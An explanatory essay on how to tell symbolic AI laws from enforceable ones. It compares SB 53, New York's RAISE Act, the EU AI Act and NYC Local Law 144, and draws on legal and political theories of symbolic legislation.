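# Symbolic and enforceable AI laws: how to tell whether a law changes what AI developers do

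## Background: the laws, orders and promises addressed to AI developers

Since 2023, governments in North America, Europe and Asia have made a growing number of rules for AI developers, the companies that train AI models. Legislatures have passed statutes, American presidents have signed executive orders, and officials have obtained public promises, mostly from *frontier developers*, the few companies that train the most capable models. Some of these measures bind the companies, while others mainly show that a government has acted.

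A *symbolic law* is mainly meant to express a position or reassure the public, whether or not it changes the conduct it covers. An *enforceable law* has a duty clear enough to breach, a way to detect breaches, and someone able and willing to penalize them. A law can be both, as when a governor signs an enforceable law for publicity. A measure without penalties may still change what a company does if the company worries about its reputation.

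To tell whether a government's rule for AI companies has changed anything, one has to start with what sort of rule it is. Neither the announcement of the rule nor a company's statement that it complies can settle the question.

### Statutes, orders, promises and codes

A *statute* comes from a legislature and binds everyone who fits its definitions, whether or not they agree to it. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts heavier duties on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Removing a statute takes another statute, a court ruling or, for an American state law, an act of Congress that overrides it.

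That makes statutes the most durable of these instruments, but they can still change. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. She signed the amended version in March 2026, before any company had to obey the December text. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the changes as a substantial overhaul. In Europe, legislators have postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems inside regulated products (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). State laws in the United States also remain at risk of being overridden. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft from Senate negotiators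 that would do this.

A US president can issue an *executive order* without a vote in Congress. The order instructs federal agencies, and it binds companies only where an existing statute lets those agencies make demands of them. The next president can revoke it the same way. Joe Biden issued Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI, in October 2023, and Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025.

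Trump's AI orders have differed in whom they address and what they require. An order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules from CSIS, a Washington research institute. An order of June 2026 concerned the developers themselves. Before it was issued, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, had talked of a process to prove future models safe before their release. The order instead made it voluntary for companies to give the government early access to their models.

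A *voluntary commitment* is a public promise by a company to a government, with no legal penalty of its own for breaking it. It covers only the companies that make it, and they can drop it at any time. Seven companies made such promises to the White House in July 2023. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight of them, including to have testers attack new models to find dangerous behaviour ("red-teaming"), to guard unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to publish reports on what major new models can and cannot do.

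The wording of the promises limits what an outsider can test. Where a promise mentions particular models, it covers only generative models more powerful overall than GPT-4 and every other model released at the time. The companies also intended the promises to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", but the text doesn't specify who decides when that has happened. When eight more companies joined in September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) presented the promises as a stopgap, calling them a bridge to government action.

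The EU's *code of practice* is a document that developers of general-purpose models (models that can do many different tasks) may sign to show that they meet the AI Act. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, with more than 1,400 participants. The European Commission states that the code creates no obligations beyond those already in the Act. A signatory may withdraw at any time, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

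The EU's code is therefore voluntary in a different sense from the 2023 White House promises, which no statute backed. A company that leaves the code must still meet all its obligations under the AI Act and prove its compliance another way, for instance by comparing its own measures with the code's and explaining the gaps. It may also face more requests for information, because regulators will know less about how it works. The developer xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show compliance on transparency and copyright by other means, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

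### The measures in order

| Measure | Kind | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | Voluntary commitment | July 2023; more companies in September 2023 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Executive order | October 2023; revoked January 2025 |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Voluntary commitment | May 2024 |
| EU AI Act | Statute | In force August 2024; duties for general-purpose models from August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 |
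| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Code of practice | Published July 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Statute | Signed September 2025; in force January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Statute | Signed December 2025; amended March 2026; in force January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Statute | Signed July 2026; in force January 2027 |

A law can enter into force before anyone has to comply with it. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026), but developers of general-purpose models had no duties under it for another year. Fines for breaching those duties became possible a year after that, and models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A search for breaches by these developers in the autumn of 2024 would have found none because their duties had not yet begun.

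The same caution applies to the newest American laws. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Illinois is the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier models. But many of the law's substantive duties begin only in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). As of December 2026, neither the Illinois law nor New York's has taken effect, so any change in conduct so far would have to come from companies preparing early.

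### Safety frameworks

Most of these measures rely on a *safety framework*, a developer's published account of how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. Several companies began publishing these frameworks voluntarily in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish them, and four more joined later. The deadline was the next summit, in France, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

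Most frameworks centre on what the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls an "if-then commitment". The developer picks a danger, such as help with making biological weapons, and sets a threshold, for instance that a model could meaningfully assist a novice. It says in advance what it will do if a model reaches that threshold, such as tighten security around the weights, limit who may use the model and monitor its use. It tests the model against the threshold before release. If the tests cannot rule out that the model has crossed it, the developer may apply the safeguards anyway, as several did in 2025.

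Frameworks differ considerably in what they require after a bad result. Among the versions that Bengio and colleagues compared, OpenAI's called for halting further development at its highest risk level until safeguards met a set standard, while NVIDIA's called for a detailed risk assessment and approval from an independent committee. xAI based its thresholds on public benchmark scores. Frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk limits that aviation and nuclear power regulators use, so readers often cannot tell how much risk a company has agreed to tolerate.

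Legislators seem to have built on a document that companies invented for themselves largely because bills based on it could pass. CSIS compared nine texts: six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU code, the Seoul commitments and a proposal from the developer Anthropic. All nine asked developers to adopt a framework, publish it in some form, assess risks and reduce them. Bills that went much further fared badly. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and to undergo annual outside audits. SB 53, from the same senator, dropped both requirements and became law a year later. Legislators probably also chose this approach because nobody has settled how to measure these risks, and a law that requires each company to write down its own method means the legislature doesn't have to choose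 one.

The laws add legal requirements to the developers' promises. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)*, developers that sign the EU code must supply their frameworks to the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for AI, while California requires large developers to publish theirs and to cover models they use only internally. New York will require large developers to publish, implement and adhere to their frameworks, according to Davis Polk (2026). A company that ignores its own framework there will be breaking the law as well as a promise.

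But this way of legislating makes the laws harder to evaluate. If a statute requires companies to produce a document that many of them already produced, the document's existence afterwards is little evidence that the statute had an effect.

### Compliance, effect and reduced harm

People who ask whether an AI law "works" may be asking whether the company complies (does what the text requires), whether the law caused the change in what the company does, or whether that change reduced harm. A yes to one question does not imply a yes to the next.

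Tarn, an invented developer, published a safety framework in 2024 and has revised it every spring since. In 2026 a law comes into force that requires every frontier developer to publish a framework and review it once a year. Tarn publishes its spring revision on the usual date. The new version adds a test of whether Tarn's models can help an amateur break into a hospital's computers, and a rule that Tarn will restrict any model that can.

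Tarn complies with the law because it has a published framework and has reviewed it within the year. The law did not cause the revision. Tarn's board approved and paid for the new test before any legislator had drafted the bill, and would have gone ahead without one. We can stipulate this because Tarn is invented, but with a real company it is usually the hardest thing to find out. We don't know whether the revision reduced harm, since nobody used a Tarn model to attack a hospital in the year before the revision or the year after.

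The *effect* of a law is the difference between what developers did and what they would have done without it. We can observe what they did, but we have to infer what they would have done, which is called the *counterfactual*. In Tarn's case, we infer that the law had no effect, even though Tarn complied perfectly. A law can also affect a company that breaks it. Suppose a rival with no security team hires one because it fears the law, but then violates the law by publishing its framework four months late. A third company might train its next model just below the computing threshold so that the law doesn't apply to it. That company has nothing to comply with, but the law has still affected what it does, though not in a way the law's sponsors wanted.

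Reduced harm is even harder to detect, because the harms these laws target are rare. SB 53 chiefly addresses catastrophic risk, which includes a model's contributing to the death or serious injury of 50 or more people, or to at least $1 billion in damage. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of such an event is 1% a year and a law cuts it to 0.5%. That would be a large success, but the chance of a year without catastrophe would rise only from 99% to 99.5%, so a first year without one would be almost equally likely whether or not the law had worked. Even ten such years would be weak evidence, since their probability would be about 90% without the law and 95% with it, assuming the yearly chances stay fixed. Learning about harm sooner requires looking at more frequent events, such as near misses or failed tests, and then arguing that these track the rare disasters.

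In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues considered the EU AI Act, SB 53 and a South Korean framework law, and judged it "too early to assess in detail" how the new requirements would affect either companies' risk management or actual risk outcomes. This was hard to dispute at the time, because SB 53 had been in force for about a month and the European Commission could not yet fine developers of general-purpose models.

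Some of that has changed. The Commission's AI Office began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models in August 2026, and California's law is nearly a year old. But Bengio and colleagues also found that outsiders had done little to check whether developers follow their own frameworks, partly because the frameworks were new, but also because companies disclose little and no standard external audit exists. Companies will publish more documents over time, but outsiders may still lack the access needed to check them.

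## Finding out why a law was passed

People who call an AI law symbolic often suspect that legislators passed it to calm voters or claim an achievement, and did not much care what the companies did afterwards. Political scientists, sociologists and legal scholars have proposed several explanations for why a legislature would pass such a law, and an investigator would need to look for different evidence to test each one.

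### Why legislatures pass symbolic laws

In *Symbols and Political Quiescence* (1960), the political scientist Murray Edelman tried to explain why large groups stay quiet when laws passed to protect them do little for them. He distinguished an interest in resources, meaning goods or the freedom to act, from an interest in symbols that suggest a threat is under control. An organised industry has few members, precise information and a specific goal, while the wider public is poorly organised and has only a rough idea of what is going on, so it tends to settle for reassurance. (Lauren Edelman, who studied how companies comply symbolically, is a different author.)

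Econlib's *a must read* (2010) quotes a harsher conclusion from Edelman's 1964 book, *The Symbolic Uses of Politics*. He argued that statutes such as antitrust law let organised groups claim more than they could have without the law, because voters believe that someone has dealt with the problem. He also observed that the provisions that least affect who gets what receive the most publicity. A reader can check this by comparing a bill's text with its press release. The Econlib post applied the theory to Elizabeth Warren's role in a new US consumer finance agency, and a commenter asked why financial companies were fighting her if the agency was only there to reassure people. The same question is worth asking about any law, because opposition from the regulated industry is some evidence of substance, although an industry can also exaggerate its opposition.

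The sociologist Joseph Gusfield put more weight on status than on reassurance. His 1963 book *Symbolic Crusade* traced the American prohibition of alcohol to middle-class, rural Protestants who felt they were losing their dominant position as the country became more urban, more Catholic and more secular. Writing abstinence into law confirmed that their way of life was still the respectable one, even if their neighbours went on drinking. Gusfield argues in *Class Politics and Status Politics*, a reprinted extract from the book, that what matters in such politics is what an action "has come to signify for the participants". This account fits moral legislation better than it fits reporting rules for a handful of technology companies.

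Vilhelm Aubert studied a 1948 Norwegian law that regulated the working conditions of housemaids. Its duties were clear but its penalties were hard to use, partly because a maid would have had to complain about the family whose home she worked in. *La legislación simbólica* (Ferraro, 2024), a survey of theories of symbolic law, quotes the German scholar Harald Kindermann, who saw the law as a compromise. In his reading, opponents accepted a text that went against their interests and hoped nobody would apply it, while supporters accepted weak enforcement and hoped to strengthen it later.

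David Mayhew's *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974) offers a simpler explanation, that members of the US Congress want to be re-elected. Voters reward them for taking popular positions and claiming credit, but seldom find out whether a law worked. A member who votes for a popular bill therefore gets most of the reward from the vote itself, and has little reason to check later whether the law is enforced.

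A law can also fail because it is too strict, so demanding wording doesn't show that a law works. John Dwyer's *The Pathology of Symbolic Legislation* (1990) examined the part of the US Clean Air Act that deals with hazardous pollutants. Congress had told the Environmental Protection Agency to set emission standards that were safe for health, regardless of cost or whether the technology existed. The agency could not sensibly follow that instruction as written, so, as Ferraro recounts, it delayed setting standards and interpreted the law very freely.

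### Defining symbolic law by intention, deception or result

Some scholars define symbolic laws by what legislators intended. The Spanish philosopher Manuel Atienza calls them laws that are not meant to be obeyed, or not meant to produce their declared effects. Bart van Klink, a Dutch legal theorist, defines them more broadly, as laws that legislators enact mainly to serve as symbols.

Others look for deception. *Symbolic Legislation Under Judicial Control* (Siehr, 2016) defines a symbolic law as one that cannot achieve its stated purpose and whose real purpose is hidden. The difference between the two purposes matters legally in Germany, where constitutional law includes a principle that legal norms must be truthful, though courts can enforce that principle only to some extent.

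A third approach is to look at a law's results. Fernández Blanco (2025), in *Symbolic Legislation, Efficacy, Effectiveness and Legislative Error*, calls a law predominantly symbolic when people disobey it, officials don't apply it, or it misses its goals, but part of the community still values what it stands for. Both conditions are necessary. People in some cities ignore the rules on jaywalking, but nobody values what those rules stand for, so they are ineffective but not symbolic.

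A German law of 1995 meets all three definitions. It was supposed to reduce ozone pollution by banning most cars from the roads on high-ozone days, but it had so many exemptions that the bans almost never applied. In 2000 and 2001, the researcher Jens Newig interviewed the politicians responsible for the law. They had known it would have no practical effect and had not wanted it to, but public worry about health had forced them to do something. Public attention to the issue declined after the law passed.

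Few cases are this simple. The definitions disagree, for example, about a ban on Holocaust denial, a case Ferraro uses. Suppose that the ban is clear, that would-be deniers keep quiet for fear of the penalty, and that legislators passed it chiefly to condemn denial. It is then symbolic by van Klink's test of intention, but not by deception, since the legislators hid nothing, or by result, since people obey it. On Fernández Blanco's account, an abortion ban is symbolic by result but not by intention. She thinks that legislators sincerely meant to protect the fetus, but that such bans barely reduce abortions.

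| Law | By intention | By deception | By result |
|---|---|---|---|
| German ozone law | Symbolic | Symbolic | Symbolic |
| Ban on Holocaust denial | Symbolic | Not symbolic | Not symbolic |
| Abortion ban, as Fernández Blanco describes it | Not symbolic | Not symbolic | Symbolic |

Intention and deception are both hard to establish. Legislators don't state in a statute that they hope people will break it, and a vague clause may come from bad faith or bad drafting. It can also be unclear who is deceiving whom. Legislators who cannot agree sometimes choose wording vague enough for each side to interpret its own way, and leave officials to decide the matter later. Each side may then believe it has outwitted the other. Ferraro therefore drops both tests and calls a law symbolic when its symbolic functions matter more than its other functions. Under this definition, "symbolic" is not a criticism,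 and a law can be more or less symbolic.

The definition by result has a different weakness, which matters for AI. Fernández Blanco distinguishes people who happen to do what a rule prescribes, people who know the rule and do it, and people who do it because of the rule. She adopts the second standard because motives vary from day to day. Her example is a restaurant owner who usually refrains from smoking indoors for her customers' sake, and does so because of the ban only on her worst days. That standard is reasonable for smoking bans, but it would immediately count a law that orders AI companies to publish documents they already publish as a success, even if the law changed nothing.

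### How a law might work without penalties

Defenders of symbolic laws argue that stating a position can itself change conduct, a view called the *expressive theory of law*. Cass Sunstein's *On the Expressive Function of Law* (1996) argues that a law can shift social norms, meaning people's sense of what others approve of. A rule that dog owners must clean up after their dogs may work with hardly any fines, because it gives bystanders the confidence to complain and leads owners to expect complaints.

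Richard McAdams, in *The Expressive Powers of Law* (2015), describes two ways this could happen. People can learn from a law what others will do, which helps when everyone wants to coordinate. For example, drivers who want to avoid a crash will follow a rule about who goes first even if no police officer is watching. People can also learn about public attitudes from a law, since legislators usually have a fair idea of what voters will condemn.

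Whether the first mechanism helps with AI depends on what the developers want. Suppose each of five companies would publish its safety tests if it expected the other four to do the same. A statute could create that expectation without any fines. But if each company would rather keep its results secret while its rivals publish, knowing that they will publish gives it no reason to join them. It would need to face a penalty for secrecy, either from the law or from its customers and employees.

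An expressive explanation of a particular law is weaker if companies changed their conduct before the legislature acted, because the law then followed the norm. It is also weaker if companies carry out the duties that have penalties and neglect those that don't, or if they wait to comply until fines become possible. The EU's rules for general-purpose models allow a rough test of whether companies wait, because the duties began a year before the fines. The test is rough because a company that acted early may have been preparing for the fines.

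Bans on smoking in enclosed public places show how hard it is to isolate the effect of the message a law sends. Fernández Blanco cites combined studies in which hospital admissions for acute coronary syndrome, which includes heart attacks, fell by 16–17% in the first year of such bans. But the bans also came with fines, and in many countries smoking was already becoming less acceptable.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

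California's path from SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, to SB 53 left an unusually full record. Besides requiring shutdown controls and audits, SB 1047 would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators. It would also have created a state Board of Frontier Models and made operators of computing clusters check whether customers intended to train a covered model. If a model caused death, injury or property damage, its developer could have owed up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it ($10 million if the computing cost $100 million), and up to 30% for a repeat offence. The state's attorney general could also have sought damages.

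In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not take into account whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and that it was not based on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading. But he agreed with state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and he called for clear and enforceable consequences for "bad actors".

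Newsom then convened a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Its final report, in June 2025, favoured transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and third-party assessment, but did not endorse any particular bill.

About three weeks later, Wiener expanded SB 53, which until then had dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The new version, which he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025), required the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and report *critical safety incidents*, such as the theft of model weights, to the state. It set no standard that the protocols had to meet. That July, with Wiener's agreement, the Assembly committee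 added annual outside audits starting in 2030. Legislators removed the audits before the bill reached Newsom.

### Testing four explanations

Edelman's theory suggests that if California's politicians mainly wanted to send a signal, they would publicise whatever committed them to least. CalCompute fits this prediction well. Wiener called it part of "a bold industrial strategy" that would give startups and academics free or cheap computing. But the July text only set up a consortium to report on how to build the cluster, and CalCompute could not operate until the legislature funded it.

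Signalling is a weaker explanation for the rest of the bill. In the July text, if an employee showed that whistleblowing had contributed to a punishment, the company would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the punishment anyway. Legislators who only wanted publicity did not need that clause. The industry also objected. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents, while the California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade groups opposed the bill unless legislators amended it.

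Industry pressure better explains what legislators removed. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened SB 53 after technology companies lobbied them, and CSIS links the loss of mandatory outside evaluation in both California and New York to industry opposition. The timing of the audit requirement supports this explanation. The committee had acknowledged that there were too few qualified auditors and had already responded by delaying the requirement until 2030. Because that was more than four years away, a shortage in 2025 explains the deletion less well than company opposition does, although the sequence of events alone doesn't show who asked for it.

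Companies also supplied ideas. Anthropic published a proposal for transparency rules on 7 July 2025. The committee's analysis for its hearing nine days later added a revenue threshold of $100 million to the bill, citing Anthropic's recent use of that figure. This is direct evidence that a developer influenced the text, but not that Anthropic was trying to escape regulation, because the threshold protected small startups and Anthropic's revenue was well above it.

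If the two sides compromised honestly, we would expect some of the disputed requirements to survive in milder forms, and some did. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, whereas the July version of SB 53 required them to disclose whether they could. The final law similarly lets developers choose whether to use outside evaluation but requires them to disclose their choice. Wiener described the July bill as "a work in progress" and invited interested parties to help refine it. After losing SB 1047 to a veto, he had good reason to accept disclosure requirements. But compromise is hard to distinguish from pressure, because the strength of a sponsor's opponents determines how much the sponsor has to concede.

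Newsom's own explanation was that regulation should rest on evidence, and much of SB 53 would help to gather it. Through incident reports and whistleblowers, the state can learn things that only the companies knew before. The committee's amendments also required the attorney general to publish an annual summary of the reports, without naming companies.

Two facts suggest that this was not the full explanation. First, the working group had called third-party assessment "essential for building a more complete evidence base", because developers alone cannot fully understand their models' risks. A legislature that cared only about evidence would have kept the audits. Second, SB 53 uses the same computing threshold as SB 1047 and adds a revenue test that limits its heavier duties to even fewer companies. If focusing on the largest models created a false sense of security in 2024, it presumably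 still did in 2025. Newsom could reasonably reply that narrow coverage matters less in a law that mostly requires disclosure, but that would mean he objected to SB 1047 mainly because of how much it required.

A mixture of motives best fits the record. Lawmakers probably centred SB 53 on disclosure and reporting because they wanted evidence, and probably dropped the audits because industry opposed them. Signalling explains some of the publicity but not the bill itself, which trade groups were still fighting after its author had given up most of what they disliked in SB 1047.

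### Bills that resemble what companies already do

This happened outside California too. In its 2026 comparison of frontier AI rules, CSIS found that the most demanding state bills made little progress, while "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice have become law". New York's legislators stripped the RAISE Act of mandatory audits, whistleblower protections and a duty not to deploy models that posed too high a risk. CSIS suggests that SB 53 may have had a "lock-in effect", in which one state enacted a version that the industry could accept and others then moved towards it.

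The draft findings in California's SB 53 stated that developers had "already voluntarily committed" to creating safety protocols and releasing the results of risk assessments. Senator Scott Wiener said the bill would codify those commitments and so create "a level playing field". A company that already meets its commitments may welcome a law that requires its rivals to meet them too.

The CSIS finding is good evidence about which bills can pass, but weak evidence about why legislators chose them. They may have copied industry practice because companies insisted, because it was the best practice anyone had developed, or because it was all that a majority could agree on. Companies may also have adopted practices that they expected governments to require. CSIS describes a "coevolution" of rules and practice among a small group of people. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, for example,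 supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU's code of practice. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford helped write California's expert report and was a vice-chair for the EU code.

The sample is also small. CSIS compared six state bills, four of which had passed their legislatures and two of which were still under consideration. The only one to have failed outright was SB 1047, which passed but was vetoed, so the pattern depends heavily on that veto and on the clauses that legislators removed from other bills. Illinois is a partial counterexample to the idea that the industry can block anything it dislikes, since its legislature approved SB 315 with mandatory audits.

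### Evidence that a reader can use

The dated versions of a bill are usually the best place to start, because they show what legislators changed and when. They also show which text legislators voted on. California's Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 before Wiener added the transparency duties, so the vote does not show unanimous support for them.

Committee analyses explain what each amendment was for and who supported or opposed the bill, but they are not neutral. The analysis of SB 53 argues at length for outside audits, and the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, authored a separate bill on AI auditing.

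Lobbying records can show which organisations were active while a clause was under discussion. In California, organisations that employ lobbyists file quarterly reports of their spending and the bills they tried to influence. The reports don't break down the spending by bill or show which clause an organisation wanted to remove. Heavy spending just before a clause was deleted would strengthen the case that industry pressure caused the deletion, but wouldn't prove it. Letters in which organisations asked for the deletion would be better evidence.

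A budget is harder to fake than a speech, because enforcing a law requires paying people to read the reports and investigate breaches. A reader can therefore check whether the responsible office received money or staff. A missing appropriation doesn't prove bad faith, since a state may be short of money, but it is more suspicious if the sponsors keep advertising the unfunded programme. Sometimes the best evidence comes much later. Newig obtained politicians' admissions about the ozone law five years after it passed, when they had less reason to pretend.

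Even if legislators admitted their motives, that would not prove whether a law is weak or strong. Legislators may vote for a bill purely for publicity and still create a duty that an attorney general can enforce in court. The officials who enforce it may belong to another party or take office years later, and they may care about the law even if its sponsors did not. Supporters of Norway's housemaid law hoped for roughly this. Conversely, a legislator who sincerely wanted air free of dangerous pollution could have voted for the clause that left the Environmental Protection Agency unable to set workable standards.

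## Reading the text for what can be enforced

Knowing why legislators passed a law doesn't settle whether anyone can enforce it. For that, a reader needs the enacted text, because summaries often leave out the definitions and exceptions that matter most. Eight questions cover most of what to look for:

1. Whom does the law cover, and who decides?
2. What exactly must they do?
3. Who writes the standard?
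4. What triggers the duty?
5. How would a breach come to light?
6. Who may enforce the law?
7. What is the sanction?
8. What delays, cure periods or exemptions apply?

California's SB 53, the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and New York City's Local Law 144 differ considerably in what can be enforced. The New York law regulates employers and employment agencies that use AI to screen job candidates, not the developers who train it, but its duties are unusually specific and its fines accrue daily.

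### Who has a duty, and when

SB 53's threshold of 10^26 computing operations counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training. The enacted text, which the legal archive AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), doesn't require a company to tell the state that it has crossed the threshold. Each company is therefore the first to decide whether the law covers it, and outsiders often don't know how much computing a model took. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identified only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI met the revenue test for the heavier duties.

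The AI Act leaves less up to the company. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations (European Commission, 2025), a tenth of California's threshold. Under *Article 52*, the model's provider (roughly, the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market) must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The provider can argue that the model doesn't belong in the category. The Commission can also designate models itself, so a company can't escape the duties by failing to notify it.

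A duty is easiest to enforce when an outsider can tell on any given day whether a company has met it. Local Law 144 sets a duty of this kind. According to the text in AGORA's *NYC Local Law 144* (2021), an employer may not use a screening tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. But a duty can be clear without changing the conduct that people worry about. The law doesn't require the tool to pass the audit, so an employer could publish results showing that its software favours men and keep using it without breaching this law, although discrimination law might still forbid it.

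Someone has to fill in the details of vaguer duties. *Article 55* of the AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to test them with methods "reflecting the state of the art" and to provide an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection". Until European standards bodies produce a formal standard, developers may use the code of practice to show that they comply. If nobody writes such a standard, or the regulated companies control the drafting, the duty may come to require only what companies already do. SB 53 goes further by having each large developer write its own standard.

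The event that triggers a duty can also make it much narrower than it sounds. SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer releases a new or "substantially modified" model, but the developer explains in its own framework how it decides when a modification is substantial. A model used only inside the company doesn't trigger a public report. Large developers must instead send summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use to the state, every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that they specify.

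The definition of a critical safety incident is even narrower, counting theft of model weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a company's weights but had not yet hurt anyone with them, the theft alone would not require the company to tell California. The San Francisco Public Press reports that earlier drafts required companies to report such thefts even without physical harm.

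### Finding and punishing a breach

Anyone can see whether a company has published a framework, but perhaps only a few employees would know if it skipped a test promised in that framework. SB 53 requires no outside audits and creates no inspection power. Americans for Responsible Innovation therefore expects enforcement to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions (*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard*, 2025). Developers may also redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, though they must describe what they removed and keep the full version for five years.

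The European Commission has much stronger tools. *Article 92* allows it to evaluate a model when a company's documents don't settle whether the company complies. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can ask for source code, model weights and the same access as the company's employees. It can also make the company switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. Otherwise, the company could watch the tests and adjust its model to pass them.

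Detection is weakest when a breach keeps the people it affects from learning about it. New York's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection accepts complaints about missing audits and notices, according to its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. But a candidate who never received a notice may not know that software screened her, and so may have no reason to complain.

A law also needs an enforcer who wants to act. In California, only the attorney general can sue for SB 53's civil penalties, so an uninterested attorney general could leave them unused. The city enforces Local Law 144, but the law preserves any right that candidates have to sue. In Europe, the Commission imposes the fines, and businesses that build products on a model can complain to the Commission about the model's developer.

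A law's penalties may cover fewer companies than its duties do. SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents and publish basic transparency reports, but its $1 million penalty applies only to *large* frontier developers. A company with $400 million in revenue could fail to report an incident and owe no penalty under that clause, though other California laws might still apply.

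Finally, a law can postpone or excuse compliance with its requirements. A cure period gives a company time to fix a breach before any penalty applies. If a law allowed 60 days after a warning to fix any breach, a company could safely ignore the law until the warning came. None of the three laws has a general cure period, but all have exceptions. *Article 53* excuses open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government.

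| Question | SB 53 | AI Act, general-purpose models | Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | "Frontier developers", above 10^26 operations; "large" ones also have over $500 million in yearly revenue. Companies assess themselves | "Providers" of general-purpose models; more duties for "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations. Providers notify; Commission can designate | Employers and agencies using an "automated employment decision tool". They assess themselves |
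| Duty | All: publish transparency reports, report critical safety incidents, avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Large: also publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" | All: documentation, copyright policy, public summary of training content. Systemic risk: also test models, mitigate risks, report serious incidents, secure models | Obtain a yearly "bias audit", publish a summary, notify candidates and employees who live in the city |
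| Standard | Each large developer writes its own framework | General duties in the Act; detail from the code of practice or later standards | The city defines the audit; an independent auditor carries it out |
| Trigger | Release of a new or substantially modified model; change to the framework; incident | Putting a model on the EU market; crossing the threshold; incident | Using the tool to screen job candidates or employees up for promotion |
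| Detection | Published documents, incident reports, whistleblowers | Document requests, model evaluations, expert alerts, complaints | Published summaries, complaints |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | European Commission | City authorities; candidates keep existing rights to sue |
| Sanction | Up to $1 million per violation, large developers only | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction or withdrawal of the model | Up to $500 at first, then $500 to $1,500; each day of use counts separately |
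| Delays and exemptions | In force January 2026; redactions; federal contracts | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026, older models by August 2027; partial open-source exemption | In force January 2023; enforcement from July 2023 |

### When a fine deters

The economist Gary Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), treated breaking the law as a decision with costs and benefits. In the simplest version of his model, a penalty deters a company when

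*p* × *S* > *G*

where *p* is the probability that the company has to pay, *S* is the size of the penalty and *G* is what the company gains from the breach. Someone has to discover the breach, an official has to bring a case, and the case has to succeed. If each step had a 50% chance given the one before (an assumption), *p* would be only 12.5%.

SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2% of $500 million, the revenue above which its heavier duties begin. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, it would be 0.005%.

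Article 101 of the AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is the higher one for companies with turnover above €500 million. For the $20 billion developer, the maximum fine would be $600 million, which is 600 times California's penalty for one violation.

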